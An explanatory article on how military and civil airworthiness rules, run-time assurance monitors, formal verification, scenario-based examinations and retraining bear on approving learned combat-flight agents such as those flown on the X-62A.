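The Air Force published a new edition of its airworthiness certification criteria, MIL-HDBK-516D, on 29 May 2026. According to *USAF Publishes MIL-HDBK-516D, Airworthiness Certification Criteria* (lesliehenry1, 2026), a notice from the consultancy Dayton Aerospace, the new edition separates the checks that engineers must complete before flight testing from those they can leave until operational use. The firm had said earlier that the edition would replace most language about engineering processes with outcomes, each with a measurable standard.

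This could make neural networks easier to approve, because engineers can test them but cannot meaningfully trace requirements to their weights. However, a measurable standard for a safety-critical function will probably include a very low failure rate, which engineers would again have to demonstrate through flight hours.

### Civil standards for machine learning

The new standard from SAE International and EUROCAE will be called ARP6983 in the United States and ED-324 in Europe. Their joint committee has worked on it since 2019. The first ballot on the draft, which closed in April 2025, drew about 1,800 comments, and the committee then aimed to publish in June 2026. The committee's EUROCAE page, *WG-114*, now lists the standard as a draft with a target date of 31 December 2026.

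The first issue of the standard will do little to help certify a dogfighting agent, because it covers only supervised learning, in which a network learns from labelled examples, and only models that stop learning before they enter service. It also applies only up to level C, whereas an agent that can fly an aircraft into the ground would normally belong in level A. Engineers might bring the agent down to level C by adding an independent monitor, but reinforcement learning would still be outside the scope. The committee has left that to a second issue, and EUROCAE plans to publish an analysis of what is missing by 30 June 2027.

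Developers might try to get round this by training a second network to copy the agent, using the agent's own choices as labels. This would technically be supervised learning, but they would have to show that the labels were right.

The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA), which regulates civil aircraft, published the second issue of its guidance on machine learning in March 2024. The guidance covers systems that assist people or work with them under supervision, but it does not yet cover reinforcement learning either. In November 2025, EASA began consulting on formal rules for trustworthy AI. Neither document binds air forces, but manufacturers that sell to both civil and military customers will want a single way of working.

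### Pentagon rules on testing and weapons

Separate Pentagon rules cover how to test whether a weapon works as intended. In December 2024 the department issued a set of manuals on operational testing, in which ordinary military crews use a system under realistic conditions. The set includes DoDM 5000.101, on AI-enabled and autonomous systems, and DoDM 5000.100, on the test plans that programmes must write.

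If the aircraft can select and attack targets by itself, the Department of Defense's *DoD Directive 3000.09, Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023) also applies. It took effect on 25 January 2023, replacing a 2012 version. According to the text in AGORA's *DoDD 3000.09 ("Autonomy in weapon systems")*, trained operators must be able to understand the controls, see the system's status and switch its functions on and off. Most displays could show whether an agent is switched on, as the directive requires, but showing what it is about to do is much harder, as SoarTech found with its manoeuvre warning.

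On 5 June 2026, a presidential memorandum ordered the Pentagon to update the directive within 90 days and review it every year. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* (2026) notes that the directive had never had a fixed revision cycle. The deadline passed on 3 September, apparently without a published replacement.

A week after the memorandum, Senator Ruben Gallego (2026) wrote to Secretary of Defense Pete Hegseth, asking how the Pentagon would limit the risks of any revision that "compresses test, evaluation, verification, and validation". Gallego was also worried about how quickly the policy was being rewritten, according to DefenseScoop's *Lawmaker questions Pentagon's plan to revise autonomous weapons policy* (2026). Arms Control Today's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026) reports that a Senate panel has since approved its own rules. Gallego's concern is reasonable,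 because evidence on learned agents accumulates slowly and a shorter test period would produce less of it. But an annual review could help if officials use it to add requirements that testers have learned they need.

The position in late 2026 is as follows:

| Document | Status | What it offers a learned combat agent |
|---|---|---|
| MIL-HDBK-516 | Edition D, 29 May 2026 | Criteria that each programme must adapt |
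| DO-178C | Published December 2011 | A method for the monitor and other ordinary code |
| ASTM F3269 | 2021 edition | A method for containing the agent |
| ARP6983 / ED-324 | Draft, due 31 December 2026 | Nothing yet for reinforcement learning |
| EASA guidance | Second issue, March 2024; rules under consultation | Nothing yet for reinforcement learning |
| DoDM 5000.101 | December 2024 | Policy for operational testing |
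| Directive 3000.09 | January 2023; revision ordered June 2026 | Conditions for autonomous weapons |

### A flight release is not a certificate

The X-62A has flown learned agents since 2022, although no standard covers them. Kohler explains that machine learning was historically prohibited because of the high risk and the lack of independent control. The X-62A's safety pilots and original flight controls provided that control, which made the flights acceptable as experiments. The Air Force has a separate kind of approval for experiments.

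The U.S. Air Force's *Airworthiness Approvals* (2022) distinguishes a Military Type Certificate, for a design that substantially complies with its certification basis, from a Military Flight Release, for one that does not or is still in development. Every flight test of a developmental configuration needs a release, even if the basic aircraft already has a certificate. The release has an expiry date or event, usually limits the aircraft to approved test plans, and lists restrictions that the crew must observe. An official must also accept any remaining risk.

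Officials can therefore approve an experiment with an agent they know little about if it flies in daylight, over a test range, with a pilot ready to disconnect it. To remove one of these restrictions, the programme has to show that it has dealt with the risk in another way. Twenty-one safe flights with a safety pilot do not show that the agent is safe without one.

The rules allow an aircraft to enter service without certification. If an aircraft does not qualify for a certificate, the airworthiness authority can still issue a flight release for operational use. As an exception, it can issue a special release for an aircraft whose compliance nobody has determined, if there is a compelling military need and someone accepts the risk. An air force in a hurry could therefore legally put a learned agent into routine use without anyone having shown that it meets a standard, if a senior official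 was willing to accept the risk.

### Certifying the monitor instead of the agent

Engineers could leave the agent uncertified and certify the software that keeps it within safe limits. ASTM International, another standards body, describes this approach in F3269, whose 2021 edition covers run-time assurance for aircraft with "complex functions". Engineers develop the monitor, the switch and the recovery manoeuvre as rigorously as the danger requires, and the agent needs much less scrutiny. The Air Force's advisory also uses the term "complex functions" for learned software, and run-time assurance is probably one of the special architectures it refers to.

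The method fits existing rules because a monitor is ordinary software. An engineer can trace each of the eight equations in the Guardrails prediction to a requirement and test the code under DO-178C. Hobbs and colleagues stress that the monitor should be completely independent of the controller it checks, so that safety does not depend on what the network has learned.

Airworthiness has never included skill in combat, so such a certificate could cover an aircraft that is safe but useless in a fight. The monitor does not check whether the agent fights well, and an agent that keeps running into the monitor's limits may lose every fight. Air forces measure combat skill separately, and a mediocre win rate is a reason to improve the agent rather than ground the aircraft. Measuring that skill also takes much less data than showing airworthiness. About 80 fights are enough to estimate a win rate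 of 70 per cent to within ten points either way.

A monitor is a convincing way to keep the aircraft from hitting the ground, leaving the range or overloading its wings. It is much less convincing for preventing collisions with an opponent who does not follow training rules, because it cannot guard against everything that opponent might do without forbidding close combat. It also fails for weapons release, where a bad tactical choice is itself the danger.

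### Proving properties of the network

Engineers could also try formal verification, which means proving that the network obeys a rule for every input in some range. ACE's testers had to work without it.

The simplest technique passes ranges through the network instead of single numbers. Suppose a network has one input $x$ between 0 and 1, two neurons $a$ and $b$ that each pass it on unchanged, and an output of $3a-2b$. The output always equals $x$, so it lies between 0 and 1. But a program that tracks only the range of each neuron treats $a$ and $b$ as if they varied independently, and finds a range from −2 to 3. This range is safe because it contains the true one, but it is too wide to prove that the output stays below 2. In a network with many layers, the ranges can become too wide to prove anything.

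A program can get the exact answer by splitting the problem into cases. Each case fixes which neurons give zero and which pass on a positive total, which reduces the network to linear equations. A network of 300 neurons has 2<sup>300</sup> cases, or about 2 × 10<sup>90</sup>, but a good solver can rule out most of them in large groups. In 2017 a team at Stanford proved several properties of networks of this size that generated turning advice for drones to avoid other aircraft. Solvers have improved a great deal since then.

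Deciding what to prove may be harder than extending proofs to larger networks. Engineers could prove that an agent never commands more than 4 g, but one line of code after the network would enforce the same limit. The valuable properties concern what happens over time, such as never colliding with the opponent. If the agent makes ten decisions a second, a proof covering the next ten seconds has to combine 100 runs of the network with a model of the aircraft, its delays and every move the opponent could make. If the flight model is wrong, the proof may not hold for the real aircraft. There is also no complete formal definition of a good tactical choice.

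Supporters can reply that narrow proofs are still useful. Engineers might prove that the agent never pushes the nose further down when the aircraft is diving within 2,000 feet of its minimum altitude. A monitor would then intervene less often. Such a proof covers every point between the test points, which no number of flights can do. If the agent is retrained, a computer can attempt the proof again overnight.

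### Examining the agent as a pilot

An examiner judges whether a human pilot is fit to fly by watching the pilot perform a few dozen tasks, without tracing the pilot's decisions to written requirements. A similar examination could license a software agent. Javorsek pointed out that instructors already build and assess performance and trust in pilots, the same qualities car makers look for in their vehicles.

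The Air Force has a precedent for judging an aircraft more by its record than by its design. Under the airworthiness instruction that Air Force Test Center (2025) amended, engineers may assess certain small drones this way if they cannot reasonably certify the design and there is a compelling military need. They consider the drone's configuration, intended use and limits, along with the flight history of both the type and the individual aircraft. But a small drone would do far less damage in a crash than a fighter would.

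Examinations for human pilots can be short because examiners can infer a lot from a small sample of their flying. Examiners cannot do this with a neural network, because it could pass every task and still fail from a slightly different starting angle.

An examiner can compensate by setting far more scenarios. If an agent completes 3,000 randomly chosen scenarios without a dangerous error, its error rate for scenarios of that kind is, with 95 per cent confidence, no more than one in 1,000. Fatigue does not limit the number of scenarios, and the same examination covers every aircraft that carries an identical copy of the agent. Examiners would have to keep the scenarios secret and replace them after each attempt, since developers could otherwise train the agent on them. They would also have to run most scenarios in a simulator, so the result would still depend on how well the simulator matched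 the aircraft.

Because every copy of an agent is identical, a fault in it is present in the whole fleet, and an enemy who discovers the fault can use it against every aircraft. A human pilot's dangerous habit puts only one aircraft at risk, so an agent's pass mark should be higher than a person's. Examiners could also limit a licence to the tasks the agent has passed, for example allowing attacks from behind but not head-on passes. These limits would fit naturally among the restrictions in a flight release.

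These methods could work together because each covers something the others leave out. A certified monitor can keep the aircraft within fixed limits, proofs can cover some of the agent's simple reactions, and an examination can sample its tactics. Certifying the monitor is closest to practical use because it needs the fewest new rules.

### What retraining does to an approval

When engineers change ordinary software, they can often limit how much they retest. If a programmer corrects the fuel display, for example, the team can use its records to find which requirements depend on that code and repeat only the related tests. When engineers retrain a learned model, no record connects the changed weights with particular behaviour, so nobody can tell in advance which tests to repeat.

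An approval applies to a documented configuration. Under the U.S. Air Force bulletin, a change to the configuration, the restrictions, the intended use or the accepted risks requires a new approval, though officials may correct a typing error as an administrative change. The draft from SAE International and EUROCAE treats a deployed model as software that is either correct and qualified or incorrect and not qualified. If these rules applied to every new set of weights, each of ACE's almost daily updates would have needed a new approval.

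Experiments can avoid this under the Test Center's procedure. A chief engineer compares each temporary modification with the aircraft's current flight release and decides whether the release already covers it. Since September 2025, Air Force Test Center chief engineers have also been able to issue new releases if the modification complies with the handbook. If it fails to meet even one section, the centre's director of engineering decides. The commander's memorandum that made this change was due to expire after a year unless the centre wrote the change into the permanent instruction.

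A release can cover an agent that does not exist yet if the safety analysis allows for any command the agent might send, as with the X-62A's safety trips. Because the approval does not depend on the agent behaving well, it remains valid after retraining but can't be used to show that the agent does behave well.

An approval that does rely on the agent's record loses much of its support after retraining. Engineers can replay recorded fights and check whether the new version would have made the same choices. But once it makes a different choice, the rest of the recording no longer applies, because the fight would have gone another way. If the new version changes a fraction $\delta$ of its decisions at random, the chance that a recording of $N$ decisions remains valid throughout is

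$$(1-\delta)^N$$

Software that makes ten decisions a second makes 1,800 in a three-minute fight. If retraining changes one in 1,000 of them, about 17 per cent of the recorded fights remain valid from start to finish, so a record of 2,000 good fights would shrink to about 330. This count is pessimistic because many of the changed decisions would be harmless, but engineers would need further simulation to find out which.

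For routine use, an air force could freeze the agent and retrain it perhaps once a year, repeating the full examination each time. The evidence would stay valid between updates, but an enemy would have a year to study the same agent. More frequent updates would make the agent less predictable and let developers correct faults sooner, but each new version would start with a shorter track record.
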